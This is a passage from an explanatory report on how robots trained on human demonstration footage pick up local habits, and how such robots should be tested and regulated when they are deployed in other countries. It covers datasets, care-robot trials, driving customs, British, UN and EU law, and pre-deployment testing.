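Much of the new training material for manual work comes from India. Objectways films work and sells the recordings to robotics firms. Its head, Ravi Shankar, told The Indian Express that the company has people recording in India, the United States, Vietnam, Malaysia and the Philippines, and that India is the largest source. Dar (2026), in *Why workers helping train AI robots are worried about losing their jobs*, names Tamil Nadu, Gujarat and Maharashtra as states where factory workers record themselves. Other people use an Objectways app to film chores at home, such as cutting vegetables, washing utensils and folding clothes.

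The investment firm Stellaris Venture Partners estimates that robotics laboratories will need between 100 million and 1 billion hours of first-person video over the next two to three years, according to The Indian Express. Even the lower figure is about a thousand times the size of Egocentric-100K, a public collection of 100,405 hours.

Companies that buy footage may want it to match the places where they will sell robots. Manish Agarwal, co-founder of the Bengaluru company Humyn Labs, told The Indian Express that recordings from people's homes might have limited value because demand may depend on where companies want to use their humanoids. His company has committed $20 million to collecting data across India, Southeast Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. If buyers insist on local footage, there will be less mismatch between the countries where it is recorded and those where the robots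 are used. But homes probably vary more than factories, and low Indian wages give buyers a reason to accept a mismatch.

Videos filmed in India may show prescribed movements rather than Indian habits. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the race to train AI robots how to act human* (2025) describes Naveen Kumar, an Objectways employee in Karur, folding hand towels for a client in the United States. He had to take each towel from a basket on his right using only his right hand, shake it straight with both hands, fold it three times and put it in the left corner of the desk. If he took more than a minute or missed a step, he had to start again. Most of his colleagues are engineers with little practice in folding towels, and they sometimes delete 150 to 200 videos because of small errors.

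A robot trained on those towels would learn the habit of whoever wrote the instructions, rather than how people in Karur fold their own laundry. If each fold halves the towel, three folds leave it at one eighth of its full area, so a hotel whose shelves suit towels folded twice would have to refold every one.

Factory film may have the same limitation. Shoba Kirubakaran, the apron packer NPR met in Karur, was working on one brand's products, and the brand or the factory may have decided how she folded and wrapped them. To find out whether a movement is a local custom, a developer would need film from several factories that make the same product under different management.

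Consent also affects whose habits the film records. Kirubakaran had worn a camera three times, and she said nobody had told her the recordings would train robots. When an employer orders everyone on a line to wear a camera, the film shows all kinds of workers there, while paid volunteers who record themselves at home may work more carefully than usual. Dar also cites a report that some data companies offer factories a productivity analysis in exchange for access. Workers who suspect that managers are timing them may hurry, and the film would then record that hurried pace as if it were normal.

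### Which countries do the public datasets cover?

Public collections are easier to check than private film, but many give little information about countries. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) compares its own collection of head-camera film with earlier ones. The table gives the paper's figures, and "no country given" means the comparison doesn't name one.

| Collection | Hours | People who recorded it | Places |
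|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | 100 | 37 | 45 kitchens in four cities |
| Ego4D | 3,670 | 931 | 74 locations in nine countries |
| Ego-Exo4D | 1,286, of which 221 from head-worn cameras | 740 | 13 cities |
| EgoVerse | 1,362 | 2,087 | 240 scenes, no country given |
| DROID (robot arm) | 350 | 50 | 52 buildings, no country given |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | No count given | Manual labour, no country given |
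| HubEgo-100K | 10,124 | 12,227 | 15,548 workplaces and homes, locations removed |

Darkhalil, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark VIdeo Segmentations and Object Relations*, note that participants in the EPIC-KITCHENS dataset came from 10 nationalities and recorded in four countries. They nevertheless call the footage "in no way representative" of kitchen activity worldwide, or even within those four countries. Because the dataset includes only 37 people, one cook can make up most of what it shows of a country.

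Zamani and Ziaeetabar (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video*, describe the four cities as Western. Ego4D is the most geographically diverse collection in their survey, but its camera wearers are concentrated in cities and college towns, and recording during the pandemic skewed the footage towards life at home. The written descriptions that accompany such footage are overwhelmingly in English. Zamani and Ziaeetabar warn that systems trained on such material may do worse in other cultures and languages. This is a reasonable inference from the gaps in the data, but they don't measure the loss.

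Darkhalil and colleagues trained a model to trace the outlines of objects through short video sequences. It scored lower in kitchens it had not seen in training, even though they came from the same collection of videos. On one test set it scored 75.8 overall and 71.2 in the unseen kitchens, and on another it scored 78.0 and 76.6. A researcher who tested such a model in a new country would have to show a larger drop than this before attributing it to the country.

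HubEgo-100K's contributors film their own unscripted work in trades from bricklaying to watch repair. No one accounts for more than 0.22% of the hours, so one person's quirks are unlikely to dominate. But to protect privacy, Amirian and colleagues removed locations, sound and anything that identifies contributors. The count of twelve thousand contributors doesn't show whether they come from one region or from all over the world. Developers can test a policy on contributors who weren't in its training data, but they can't use the released data to hold back a country for testing or to add a region code like the one AnyD uses for driving.

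The same privacy rules remove much of the footage of how people behave around each other. Amirian and colleagues cut footage that shows other people's faces, with a margin of five seconds, and leave out care work on another person. They label only about six minutes of the 10,124 hours as human interaction or handing things over. A policy trained on this footage would have almost no examples of how close people stand or who steps aside, which are the habits most likely to cause trouble when the people nearby expect something else. It would have to learn these habits from other data, perhaps from the few operators who steer the company's robots.

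### What survives the conversion from film to motion?

Converting a human hand's motion into a robot's discards most of the detail. A simple gripper needs seven numbers at each moment: three for its position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. A human hand also has about twenty joint angles, most of which a two-fingered gripper cannot reproduce.

Handheld grippers avoid that conversion, but they change how people work. For *Textile factory workers in India are teaching AI*, Hadid (2026) visited a room in Karur where young men with head cameras used handheld claws to screw lids on and off bottles of different sizes and materials. People using a claw can't roll a lid between finger and thumb, so they have to turn the wrist and take a new grip. The film therefore shows a workaround, as remote-control recordings can.

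Robots are more likely to pick up habits that don't depend on fingers. The examples in this table are illustrations, and the last column assumes a robot with two simple grippers.

| Habit | What a head camera records | What the robot could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps, such as wiping the table before sweeping the floor | The whole sequence, if the clip is long enough | The same order |
| Choice of tool, such as a knife or a peeler | The tool in use | The same choice, if it can hold the tool |
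| Where things go | The shelf, basket or corner | The same kind of place, if the room has one |
| What counts as finished | The final state, if the clip includes it | When to stop |
| Waiting and checking | Little, if editors cut scenes without hands | Mostly lost |
| Finger movements | Partly hidden by the object | Mostly lost |
| Posture, such as sitting on the floor | The height of the work, but little of the body | Mostly lost |

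People use different tools even for the same simple task. Darkhalil and colleagues give the example of peeling a carrot, which one person does with a peeler over a bowl and another with a knife on a chopping board. A robot trained on film of the second person would use a knife. That person might have chosen the knife because of custom, personal preference or what was in the drawer.

Written labels can omit a choice that is visible in the footage. When Darkhalil and colleagues listed the objects in use, they found that people describing their own actions often leave out obvious objects, such as the chopping board when cutting celery. A robot trained mainly on such descriptions may learn the step but not the local way of doing it. More detailed labels preserve more of this information. HubEgo-100K gives each clip a machine-written instruction that lists the goal, actions and objects in order,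 so the text could record a local sequence even if no software converts the hand movements.

A robot can pick up storage habits from how often objects come from each place in its training data. Darkhalil and colleagues traced objects to where they had come from in 222 examples from EPIC-KITCHENS. They came from the fridge in 37% of cases and a cupboard in 31%, so a model could be right more than a third of the time by always answering "fridge". If people in the target country keep eggs or sauces in a cupboard, a robot that relies on such frequencies would look in the fridge first, and might put the shopping away there too.

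Whether a robot learns when a job is finished depends on how the demonstration videos are edited. The HubEgo-100K software keeps the stretches in which hands perform the named task, cuts out long stretches without hands, and splits anything over 30 minutes into equal parts. A clip may therefore end in the middle of a job. The software may also cut the time when a cook leaves a pan to soak or a tailor steps back to inspect a seam. A policy trained on these clips could learn to scrub without soaking first and never check its work.

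A habit that survives can do harm even when the robot moves normally. Suppose households in the source country use white cloths for tables and blue ones for floors, and households in the target country do the opposite. A robot that learned which cloth to use from film of the source country will wipe the dining table with the cloth its owners use on the floor. It could still get a perfect score on a test that checks only whether the table looks clean.

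### How strongly does film shape a robot?

Robots can learn things from video of people that are missing from the robots' own recordings. Amirian and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kareer and colleagues in which video of people helped only after training on a wide enough range of scenes, tasks and robots. In one example, the success rate rose from 32% to 71% in a setting that appeared only in the human data. A robot that can learn about a new setting from video could plausibly also learn how people in that setting do things.

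The influence can also be slight. In another study they cite, Long and colleagues added Ego4D film to robot data. The robot did worse with the unedited film than with robot data alone, and better with film that had a steady camera and visible hands, but the differences were only about one or two percentage points. Some developers use human film only to train the part of a system that interprets images. The robot then learns what a bottle looks like from the film, but it learns how to handle one from demonstrations in which people steer it, so any habits in its movements would come mostly from those people.

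Those people may be few, because varied demonstrations can worsen a robot's performance in small projects. Amirian and colleagues cite an experiment in which 300 demonstrations from six operators of mixed skill produced a less successful policy than 200 from one experienced operator. This gives developers a reason to hire a few skilled people or to script every movement, as with the towels. In either case, the robot learns a narrow set of habits that may not be typical of the country where the demonstrations were recorded.

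The benefit of collecting demonstrations in many places is clearer than the benefit of using many demonstrators. In a study by Lin and colleagues, a policy for pouring water scored 0.14 out of 1 in new surroundings after training in one place, and 0.74 after training in sixteen. Amirian and colleagues found no controlled study of head-camera footage that varied the number of people while keeping the hours constant, so the effect of adding demonstrators remains unknown.

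Their review covers many tests in unfamiliar rooms and homes, but it doesn't describe any as training a robot on film from one country and testing it in another. The results in new rooms don't fill this gap, because a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar kitchen without having to meet local standards. In a fair test, people from two countries would do the same chores in the same kitchens with the same tools. Researchers would train a separate policy on each group's film and compare which tools the robots picked up, where they put things and when they stopped. Because the room and equipment would be identical, any consistent difference would have to come from the people in the film.

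## Which local customs should a robot follow, and what does the law require?

A robot working abroad has good reason to follow a lawful, safe local custom if people rely on that custom to predict what the robot will do. Researchers disagree about how the robot should find out which custom applies, especially about whether it may guess a person's preferences from their nationality. For cars, the law partly determines which customs to follow. British and UN rules use a careful driver as the standard for automated vehicles, regardless of how most local people drive.

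### The case for local manners

CARESSES, a joint European and Japanese project that began in 2017, set out to build a care robot for older people that adapts to its user's culture. In *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots*, Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2017) argue that designers had worked on what a robot does and neglected how it does it. The person a robot serves determines whether it should encourage physical contact or treat a room as off-limits. They expect robots that behave the same way with everyone to fail with real users.

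Bruno and colleagues cite experiments in which people in the United States and China solved a task and could take advice from a robot. Participants trusted the robot more, and worked with it more effectively, when it followed the norms of their own culture. In another study, people preferred a robot that observed four basic social conventions to one that didn't. There is weaker evidence that people accept a robot more readily the closer its manners are to those of their own culture. It comes from a test in which Dutch participants met one robot with German manners and one with Japanese manners, and Bruno and colleagues call the support preliminary.

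One argument for following local customs is that people like the robot more. Another is that they find familiar behaviour easier to anticipate, which matters most for customs that coordinate movement, such as who goes first at a crossing.

Bruno and colleagues propose a design in which culture can discourage an action, add a step to the robot's plan, or make one option preferable to another. For instance, their robot avoids suggesting recipes to a Greek Cypriot woman and asks a Japanese woman a question before committing to a plan. Experts in nursing supply the starting knowledge as a list of rules, so a critic can find a rule and ask for its removal. A policy trained by imitation has no such list. It picks up its default manners from whoever gave the demonstrations, even if nobody states them.

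### How far from a robot do people stand?

Both sides of the dispute cite an experiment on personal distance. In *Investigating the influence of culture on proxemic behaviors for humanoid robots*, Eresha, Häring and colleagues (2013) recruited 12 Arab and 12 German participants, and half of each group were women. Each person did two tasks in random order. In one, they placed a 56-centimetre humanoid robot at a comfortable distance from another of the same height, as if the two were chatting. In the other, they placed the robot and then joined the imagined conversation. The robots neither moved nor spoke.

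| Average distance | Arab participants | German participants |
|---|---|---|
| Between two robots talking to each other | 40 cm | 42 cm |
| Between the robots, with a person in the conversation | 60 cm | 59 cm |
| From the person to the robots | 66 cm | 86 cm |

Eresha and colleagues expected the German participants to leave more space in both tasks, but the participants did so only when positioning themselves. Both groups spaced the robots similarly, which Eresha and colleagues take as a possible sign that neither group saw the robots as members of its own culture. If so, people may not want a robot to behave exactly as a local person would.

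The 20-centimetre gap is also uncertain. Eresha and colleagues report it as significant at the 1% level, but a simple comparison of the two averages, with 12 people in each group, gives a p-value of about 5%. By that comparison, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 40 centimetres. They measured each person's distance to both robots, and may have got the stronger result by treating the two measurements as separate observations.

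Preferred distances varied more between individuals than between the two groups. The standard deviation was 20 centimetres among the Arab participants and 26 among the Germans. If the distances follow bell curves, a randomly chosen Arab participant would stand farther away than a randomly chosen German one in about 27% of pairs. A robot that kept 76 centimetres from everybody would miss a person's preferred distance by about 25 centimetres (root-mean-square error). Using the average for the person's group would reduce that error by only about 2 centimetres, to about 23, even when the averages come from the same people the robot serves.

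In a follow-up, the robots walked up to participants, said hello and then spoke gibberish. They stopped at 65 centimetres in the Arab setting and 85 in the German one. Eresha and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive, though they see hints in the data that people prefer the distance observed in their own group.

Mansouri and Taylor (2023), in *Does Cultural Robotics Need Culture?*, object to comparing "German" with "Arab". "German" refers to one nationality, while "Arab" covers a large number of people of various nationalities, and they consider the term antiquated and potentially offensive. They do accept that a fixed pattern of behaviour can be a useful way to think about culture in a brief encounter, such as when a robot gives directions in a shopping centre.

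### From a national score to a robot's behaviour

Bruno, Mastrogiovanni and colleagues (2017), in *A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic*, used this finding and other published work to support a rule that a robot should stand farther from people in countries with a high individualism score. The score comes from Geert Hofstede's scales for comparing national cultures and runs from 0 to 100. It is meant to reflect whether people in a country mainly look after themselves and their immediate families or belong to tightly knit groups.

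The method sorts the scores of 110 countries into two overlapping clusters, low and high. A country can belong partly to both. In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the low cluster calls for 60 centimetres and the high cluster for 100. A country that belongs 70% to the first and 30% to the second gets

0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 100 = 72 centimetres

The calculation can use other facts about the person in the same way, and Bruno and colleagues add gender in a second example. The developer can read and change every rule, which is an advantage over a learned policy. But the calculation gives a precise distance for a country where nobody has measured how far people stand from robots.

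Hofstede designed his scales for international business. Mansouri and Taylor summarise the objections to them: the scales promote stereotypes, treat nations as uniform and use national averages in place of individual variation. Robotics experiments also have a sampling problem, because most participants are university students. A robot that learns "the German distance" from them may have learned only the distance that students keep, and may then use it with people in a care home.

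*Redefining culture in cultural robotics*, by Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri, argues against equating culture with nationality because this ignores subcultures, hides nuances within a culture, and leaves out refugees and stateless people. More data can improve a national average, but a robot that relies on national profiles would still have none to load for a stateless person.

### A default that gives way to the person

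The CARESSES researchers also wanted to avoid stereotypes. In *The CARESSES EU-Japan project*, Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot start with information about a person's cultural group and refine it as the person expresses preferences. They describe national culture as neither fixed nor uniform, so they disagree with the critics less than it first appears.

One of their scenarios shows both the appeal and the risk. A robot meets Mrs Christou, a 75-year-old Greek Cypriot who has lived in Britain since she was 20. It asks whether she would prefer to be called Kyria Maria, a respectful form of address in Greek, and she says yes. If the robot had guessed wrong, the only harm would have been an awkward question. But it has already hugged her without asking. A hug is a poor way to test a guess about someone's culture, because a person who dislikes it can object only after it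 has happened.

How quickly a bad default fades depends on how often the robot meets the same person. Suppose preferred distances within a group vary with a standard deviation of τ, and one observation of a person is accurate to within a standard deviation of σ. After n observations, the best estimate gives the group average a weight of

σ² / (σ² + nτ²)

and the person's own behaviour the rest. Take a group average of 86 centimetres, τ = 26 and σ = 15, and a person who prefers 50. The weight on the group is 25% after one observation, so the robot's estimate is already down to 59 centimetres. After three observations the weight is 10% and the estimate 54.

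A care robot therefore needs its default only briefly. A car that passes a pedestrian once cannot observe that person again, so its behavior depends largely on its default, and the quality of the local evidence behind that default matters far more than it does for the care robot.

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested robots given knowledge of residents' cultures in care homes in England and Japan. Of the 33 residents who completed the trial, 15 identified mainly with English culture, 15 with Indian culture and 3 with Japanese culture. Twelve received a robot that started with knowledge about their culture, 11 received one with a smaller, generic set of knowledge, and 10 had their usual care without a robot. Residents with a robot could use it for up to 18 hours over two weeks, and both versions adapted to the individual in the second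 week.

| Average score | Culturally adapted robot | Generic robot | No robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing before, out of 100 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 82.8 |
| Emotional wellbeing after | 89.3 | 74.9 | 67.6 |
| Robot's perceived cultural competence after one week, out of 28 | 20.8 | 19.5 | – |
| Same, after two weeks | 22.4 | 21.3 | – |

Residents with the culturally adapted robot did significantly better on emotional wellbeing than those without a robot. Much of the difference arose because scores fell by 15 points in the group without one, and Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of those residents may have been disappointed not to get a robot. The trial supports giving people a robot more clearly than adapting the robot to their culture. The adapted robot had no significant advantage over the generic one, though two comparisons of mental health came close to significance.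 The groups were too small to rule out a useful difference.

The trial is also evidence against setting a robot's manners simply by the country where it is used. All the residents who identified with Indian culture lived in England, so a developer following that rule would have treated them as English. The researchers instead asked residents how they identified themselves.

The starting topics for English residents included football, Hollywood films and the Second World War. In The Conversation's *Why robots can be culturally insensitive*, a robot talks to a man about the war on the assumption that he will be interested because he is British. Participants in the trial could be as young as 65 in 2019, which means they were born nine years after the war ended. Others were old enough to have lived through it, but a resident who lost a parent in the war might not want a robot to bring it up.

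The critics still object to starting from national culture, even if the robot adjusts later. Ornelas and colleagues want robotics to treat culture as something that emerges between people, so a robot would have to learn it where it works. Mansouri and Taylor give the example of a factory robot that spends years with the same colleagues. A worker may start putting parts near its left arm because its right arm holds a tool, and the two develop a way of working that comes from neither one's country. Mansouri and Taylor want to keep the concept of culture in robotics but define it differently for different jobs. *What is 'culture' in cultural robotics?* offers a procedure that starts from the robot's task and constructs a definition of culture to suit it.

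This suggests that a robot trained on demonstrations should take its default behavior from the place and the activity. How people pass each other in a particular hospital's corridors is better evidence than a national individualism score, and it includes patients and staff who come from elsewhere. But the critics' approach needs local observation before the robot can act sensibly, and on its first day the robot has to choose where to stand without it. The robot can reasonably start by keeping a cautious distance and asking the person, if a mistake would do little harm and there is time to ask. A car in traffic usually doesn't have that time.

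### When the custom is unsafe

Following some local customs makes a robot more predictable but also breaks the law. Drivers in many places exceed the speed limit or fail to give way at crossings, and a driving policy trained to imitate recordings of them will do the same.

The argument for copying local drivers who speed is that a lone law-abiding car can surprise people. If a motorway with a limit of 100 km/h carries 1,000 vehicles an hour in one direction, all travelling at 110 km/h, there are about 9 vehicles on each kilometre. A robot car that keeps to the limit falls 10 kilometres behind the others every hour, so about 91 of them have to overtake it, and somebody may misjudge a gap each time. If the robot car also drove at 110 km/h, nobody would need to overtake it, but it would carry 21% more energy into any crash, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

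How a car obeys the law also affects how much it surprises other drivers. If local drivers roll through stop signs, the driver behind may not expect a full stop. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 3 metres per second squared stops in 32 metres and gives that driver less than 5 seconds' notice. If it brakes half as hard, it needs 64 metres but shows its brake lights for more than 9 seconds. By braking earlier and more gently, the car can make the full stop the law requires and still give others time to adjust.

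Unlike a single car, a fleet of robot cars can also change the local custom. On a road where overtaking is impossible, one car in 20 that keeps to the speed limit can hold back the other 19. They slow down at once, but may speed up again as soon as the robot leaves the road. Changing what people expect takes longer, and the transition can be dangerous.

Suppose a share s of drivers stops for pedestrians, and pedestrians learn to step out in the same proportion of cases. Conflicts occur when a pedestrian steps out in front of a driver who doesn't stop, which happens at a rate of

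s × (1 − s)

The model gives 9 conflicts per 100 encounters when 10% of cars stop, 25 when 50% stop, and 9 again when 90% stop. A growing fleet of robot cars that always stop would therefore make the crossings more dangerous at first. In the model, pedestrians can't tell robots from other cars, and human drivers don't change their behaviour. If pedestrians recognise the robots, or if drivers begin to copy them, the dangerous middle period could be shorter or absent. Clear markings on the cars and police enforcement would help with this, unlike teaching the robots to ignore pedestrians.

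American regulators dealt with a similar custom in early 2022, when Tesla recalled 53,822 cars with a test version of its driver-assistance software. A "rolling stop" function let the cars pass stop signs at some junctions at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h) if they detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla disabled the function with a software update and reported no known crashes or injuries from it.

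Tesla's engineers had designed the recalled rolling-stop function and set the conditions for it, so they could switch it off. The car had not learned the habit from people, although the recall is sometimes taken as an example of that. If a policy had learned rolling stops from thousands of drivers, there would be no single setting to disable. Its developers would have to remove the unlawful demonstrations, penalise the behaviour in training, or add a separate check that overrides the policy. The regulator's reasoning would also apply to a learned habit, since a car that fails to stop is equally dangerous whether engineers programmed the behaviour or the car learned it from demonstrations.

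### What do British and UN rules require?

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds self-driving vehicles to a different standard from average local driving. The government must write safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer overall. To qualify as self-driving, a vehicle must also travel with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. The Act doesn't require that a vehicle never commit an offence, but a manufacturer has little room to defend speeding on the grounds that other drivers do it.

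Zebra crossings show how the standard can be stricter than the letter of the law. Under the Highway Code, drivers must give way to a pedestrian already on the crossing and should give way to one waiting to cross. If most drivers in a town ignored people at the kerb, a policy cloned from their driving would too. That might not be an offence, but it would be hard to call careful. The government has planned to start the Act's full approval scheme in the second half of 2027, separately from the earlier permits for pilot passenger services.

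UN Regulation No. 157, which applies in the countries that adopt it, has covered automated lane keeping since 2021. It uses a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark for avoiding collisions, and it requires an approved system to obey the traffic rules of the country where the car is driving. A car that crosses a border must therefore change its behaviour where the rules change, regardless of where its developers trained it.

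A broader draft regulation would cover automated driving in general. The UN working party on automated vehicles approved it in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which planned to vote on it in June. The draft came in two versions, one for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals and one for others, such as the United States and China. UN regulations normally take effect at least six months after a vote, so a regulation approved in June would be expected to take effect in early 2027. A developer needs to confirm the regulation's status in each target country, because a UN vote doesn't by itself authorise a car to drive there.

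### Does EU law require local training data?

Two articles of the EU's AI Act come close to addressing cultural transfer. Both concern high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes certain safety components of regulated products. Under Article 10(4), the data used to develop such a system must take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where it will be used, as far as its intended purpose requires. Under Article 42(1), a system is presumed to meet this requirement if its developers trained and tested it on data reflecting that setting.

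Neither Article 10(4) nor Article 42(1) requires a robot to copy local behaviour. Recordings full of speeding drivers may accurately reflect the behavioural setting, and a developer needs them to predict what other cars will do, but the robot can still follow a different standard. The presumption in Article 42(1) covers only the requirement in Article 10(4), so it doesn't establish that a system is safe.

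Articles 10 and 42 apply to fewer robots than their wording suggests. Cars and agricultural tractors have their own approval laws, and most of the Act's duties, including these two articles, don't apply to them directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's technical requirements, which include Article 10 but not Article 42, into account when it writes future approval rules for those vehicles. Vehicle law could therefore one day require carmakers to use suitable local data.

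The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties. For AI in regulated products, the start date is now 2 August 2028.

| Machine | Does Article 10(4) apply directly? | Relevant date |
|---|---|---|
| Car | No, only through future vehicle approval rules | Depends on those rules |
| Agricultural tractor | No, only through future tractor approval rules | Depends on those rules |
| Other machinery, such as a harvesting robot | Under the 2024 text, if the AI is a safety component and the machine needs an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 for any high-risk duties that still apply directly |

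For the last row, a manufacturer should check the amended list of products before relying on the 2024 text, because negotiators disagreed during the talks on the amendments about whether machinery should remain directly subject to the AI Act.

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and will affect many makers of farm robots. It excludes tractors covered by a separate approval law, but not the machinery mounted on them. A machine needs an outside assessment if it contains a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. A learned system that detects human pickers and stops the robot's arm performs such a function, but one that only chooses how to grip a strawberry probably doesn't.

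The term "self-evolving" clearly fits a robot that keeps learning in the field. It is less clear whether the term covers a policy that developers train once and then leave unchanged, as in most of the farm experiments. A manufacturer that updates its robot with local demonstrations after each season should settle with an assessment body whether the term applies to its robot before the first update.

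The Machinery Regulation also requires manufacturers, where relevant, to adapt self-evolving machines to respond to people adequately and appropriately, through words, gestures or movement, and to communicate their planned actions to operators in a way they can understand. If a harvesting cart has learned to keep moving when pickers in the target country expect it to stop, its manufacturer would have difficulty arguing that it responds to them appropriately. The requirement doesn't oblige the robot to learn every local custom, however.

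## What should a developer do before and after deployment abroad?

A developer should find out which of a robot's habits depend on other people, then watch how it would behave in the new country while a local person stays in control. The robot should take over only after that, and in stages. Companies and researchers already use most of the six steps below separately. The sequence is a proposal, and there is much less evidence for it for farm robots than for cars.

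Two invented machines, a car and a harvesting robot, will illustrate all six. The car learned in a country where drivers don't slow down for people at the kerb, and is moving to one where drivers stop. The robot learned on export farms, where people pick strawberries at 70% red and step out of the row for machines. It is moving to farms that sell locally, where people pick at 90% red and expect machines to stop.

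### 1. Record where the demonstrations came from

Ibanez-Guzman, Taourarti and colleagues describe the "locality" of driving data in the research magazine *ERCIM News*. A log reflects the roads and the weather, but also the social norms, skill, respect for the law and attitude to risk of the people on the road. Their attitude to risk depends partly on their economic needs. The article contains no measurements, but the highway recordings from Cologne and California illustrate its argument well, since nobody could interpret the difference in speed without knowing that the Californian ones were made during rush hour.

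Developers should therefore record more than the country. For each clip, the car's developer should record the city, date, hour, traffic density, speed limit, vehicle and camera position. With a code for each driver, the developer can tell one person's quirks from a general habit, and a note on pay and instructions helps separate custom from economics. For the harvesting robot, the record should include the crop variety, the point in the season, the days since the last picking, the buyer's standard, and whether the operators worked freely or followed a script.

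If the car's record lists 40 salaried drivers who worked weekdays from nine to five, the car has learned nothing from evening traffic or from drivers paid by the trip. The robot's record lists six operators and only one buyer, an exporter, so the developer can spot the ripeness problem before deployment.

A record like this can reveal mismatches only in what someone thought to write down, and it can't show how much a mismatch matters. Listing the country, region and month would rarely identify anyone, though people who collect footage often remove locations to protect privacy.

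### 2. List what the policy assumes about other people

*How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) gives a checklist for validating autonomous vehicles that includes "social norms, and customary signaling and negotiation procedures". The checklist also covers differences between countries, such as blue stop signs and traffic lights mounted sideways, and common rule-breaking, such as putting a chair in the road to reserve a parking space. Koopman and Fratrik say the list is almost certainly incomplete.

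The developer still has to answer the checklist's questions for a particular robot's policy. One way is to ask, for each action the robot takes around people, what someone else has to do for that action to go well.

| Machine | What the policy assumes | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | People at the kerb wait until it has passed | Custom, perhaps also law | Read the traffic code and count at several crossings |
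| Car | Flashing headlights mean "go ahead" | Custom | Ask local driving instructors |
| Car | Minibuses pull out without waiting | Economics | Find out how their drivers earn |
| Robot | Pickers step out of the row | Custom or economics | Watch a shift and ask about pay |
| Robot | Fruit is ready at 70% red | Economics | Ask the buyer |
| Robot | Fruit hangs clear of the leaves | Physical conditions | Photograph the rows |
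| Robot | The right moment to pull is after a short pause | Style | Compare the operators with each other |

Where the cause is uncertain, the developer should write down both candidates and leave the decision to the trials.

When listing assumptions, developers are most likely to miss the ones they share with the demonstrators. An easy safeguard is to show an hour of the training film to drivers or pickers from the target country and ask them to stop it whenever something surprises them. This step rests on expert judgement, and no experiment has measured how many dangerous assumptions developers find by making such a list.

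A developer can record a local custom without making the robot follow it. Several experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) wanted automated vehicles to adapt to informal local practices, such as customary ways of yielding. But one argued that a car should still obey the rules at roundabouts where human drivers routinely ignore them.

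### 3. Hold out whole countries in testing

A developer with demonstrations from several countries can leave one country out of training and test the policy there to simulate moving it to a new country. Splitting the recordings at random doesn't simulate this, because the same streets then appear in both training and testing. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) shows how much this overlap inflates scores by comparing driving systems trained with and without scenes from Pittsburgh, which made up 9% of the training data. Two systems that use sensors scored about 11 points higher in Pittsburgh when they had trained on it, while scores in the other cities changed by less than one point. A system without sensors gained only 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. Most of the advantage therefore came from what the sensors detected, which could be the look of the streets, their layout or the behaviour of other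 road users.

The result of a hold-out test means little without a baseline, which is the error in the same place when its data is included in training. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) reports a test on nuPlan that left out each of four cities in turn. The planner's error was 5.60 in Singapore when that city was left out, compared with 1.63 in Boston when Boston was left out. The paper concludes that training transferred only partially to Singapore, but the planner did badly there even when Singapore was in the training data, with an error between 5.10 and 5.61. This may be because Singapore supplied only about 9,000 scenes, compared with 58,000 from the three American cities.

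The car's developer should therefore train each version twice, once with data from the country in question and once without. Suppose there are data from five countries. Leaving out any one of the first four lowers the car's score there by 6 to 9 points, leaving out the fifth lowers it by 25, and leaving out a city in the home country lowers it by 5. Moving to one of the first four countries is then little worse than moving to a new city at home, but the developer should understand what went wrong in the fifth before entering a sixth.

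Developers should test the harvesting robot on a new farm, then in a new season, then on a new crop variety, and finally in a new country, since moving to a new country usually changes the other three at once. A second season on the original farm is the cheapest control.

Strong evidence shows that randomly splitting data into training and test sets overstates how well a robot will perform in new places. The evidence that it also overstates how well the robot will follow local customs is weak, because most test scores barely measure this and people in recordings can't react to what the robot does. A developer also can't learn much from five similar countries about one that differs from all of them.

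### 4. Let the policy watch before it acts

A developer can use a few hundred local photographs to find some faults before sending a car abroad. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made two edited versions of camera frames that showed a pedestrian near the car's path, one with the pedestrian removed and one made to look like night. They measured how far each edit shifted the paths that six driving policies planned for the next 2.5 seconds.

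A policy that responds to people should change its plan more when a pedestrian is missing from the picture than when the light is darker. On average, none of the six policies did. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of where the pedestrian was. Only 15 of those plans (1.9%) moved clearly away when the pedestrian was in the picture.

Yang and colleagues also compared frames from Boston and Singapore, where traffic drives on opposite sides of the road. The policies' ranking by planned driving distance held across the two cities, but the result on whether they responded to danger did not. Measuring the response to danger took hundreds of frames, compared with 51 for planned distance and 14 for lighting. A developer should therefore collect enough local frames to measure that response again. Removing a pedestrian from a frame can expose a policy that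 follows misleading cues, but it can't detect a wrong custom, because it doesn't show what the policy predicted the pedestrian would do.

For customs, the developer needs a silent trial, which engineers call shadow mode. A local person drives, while the policy receives the sensor data and calculates actions that the car doesn't carry out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a simple score for such trials in its chapter on computer networks. Adapted to driving, it is

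Δ = Ĉ(s, a of the policy) − Ĉ(s, a of the local driver)

Here Ĉ(s, a) is the predicted cost of taking action a in situation s. A positive Δ means the policy's choice looks riskier than the driver's.

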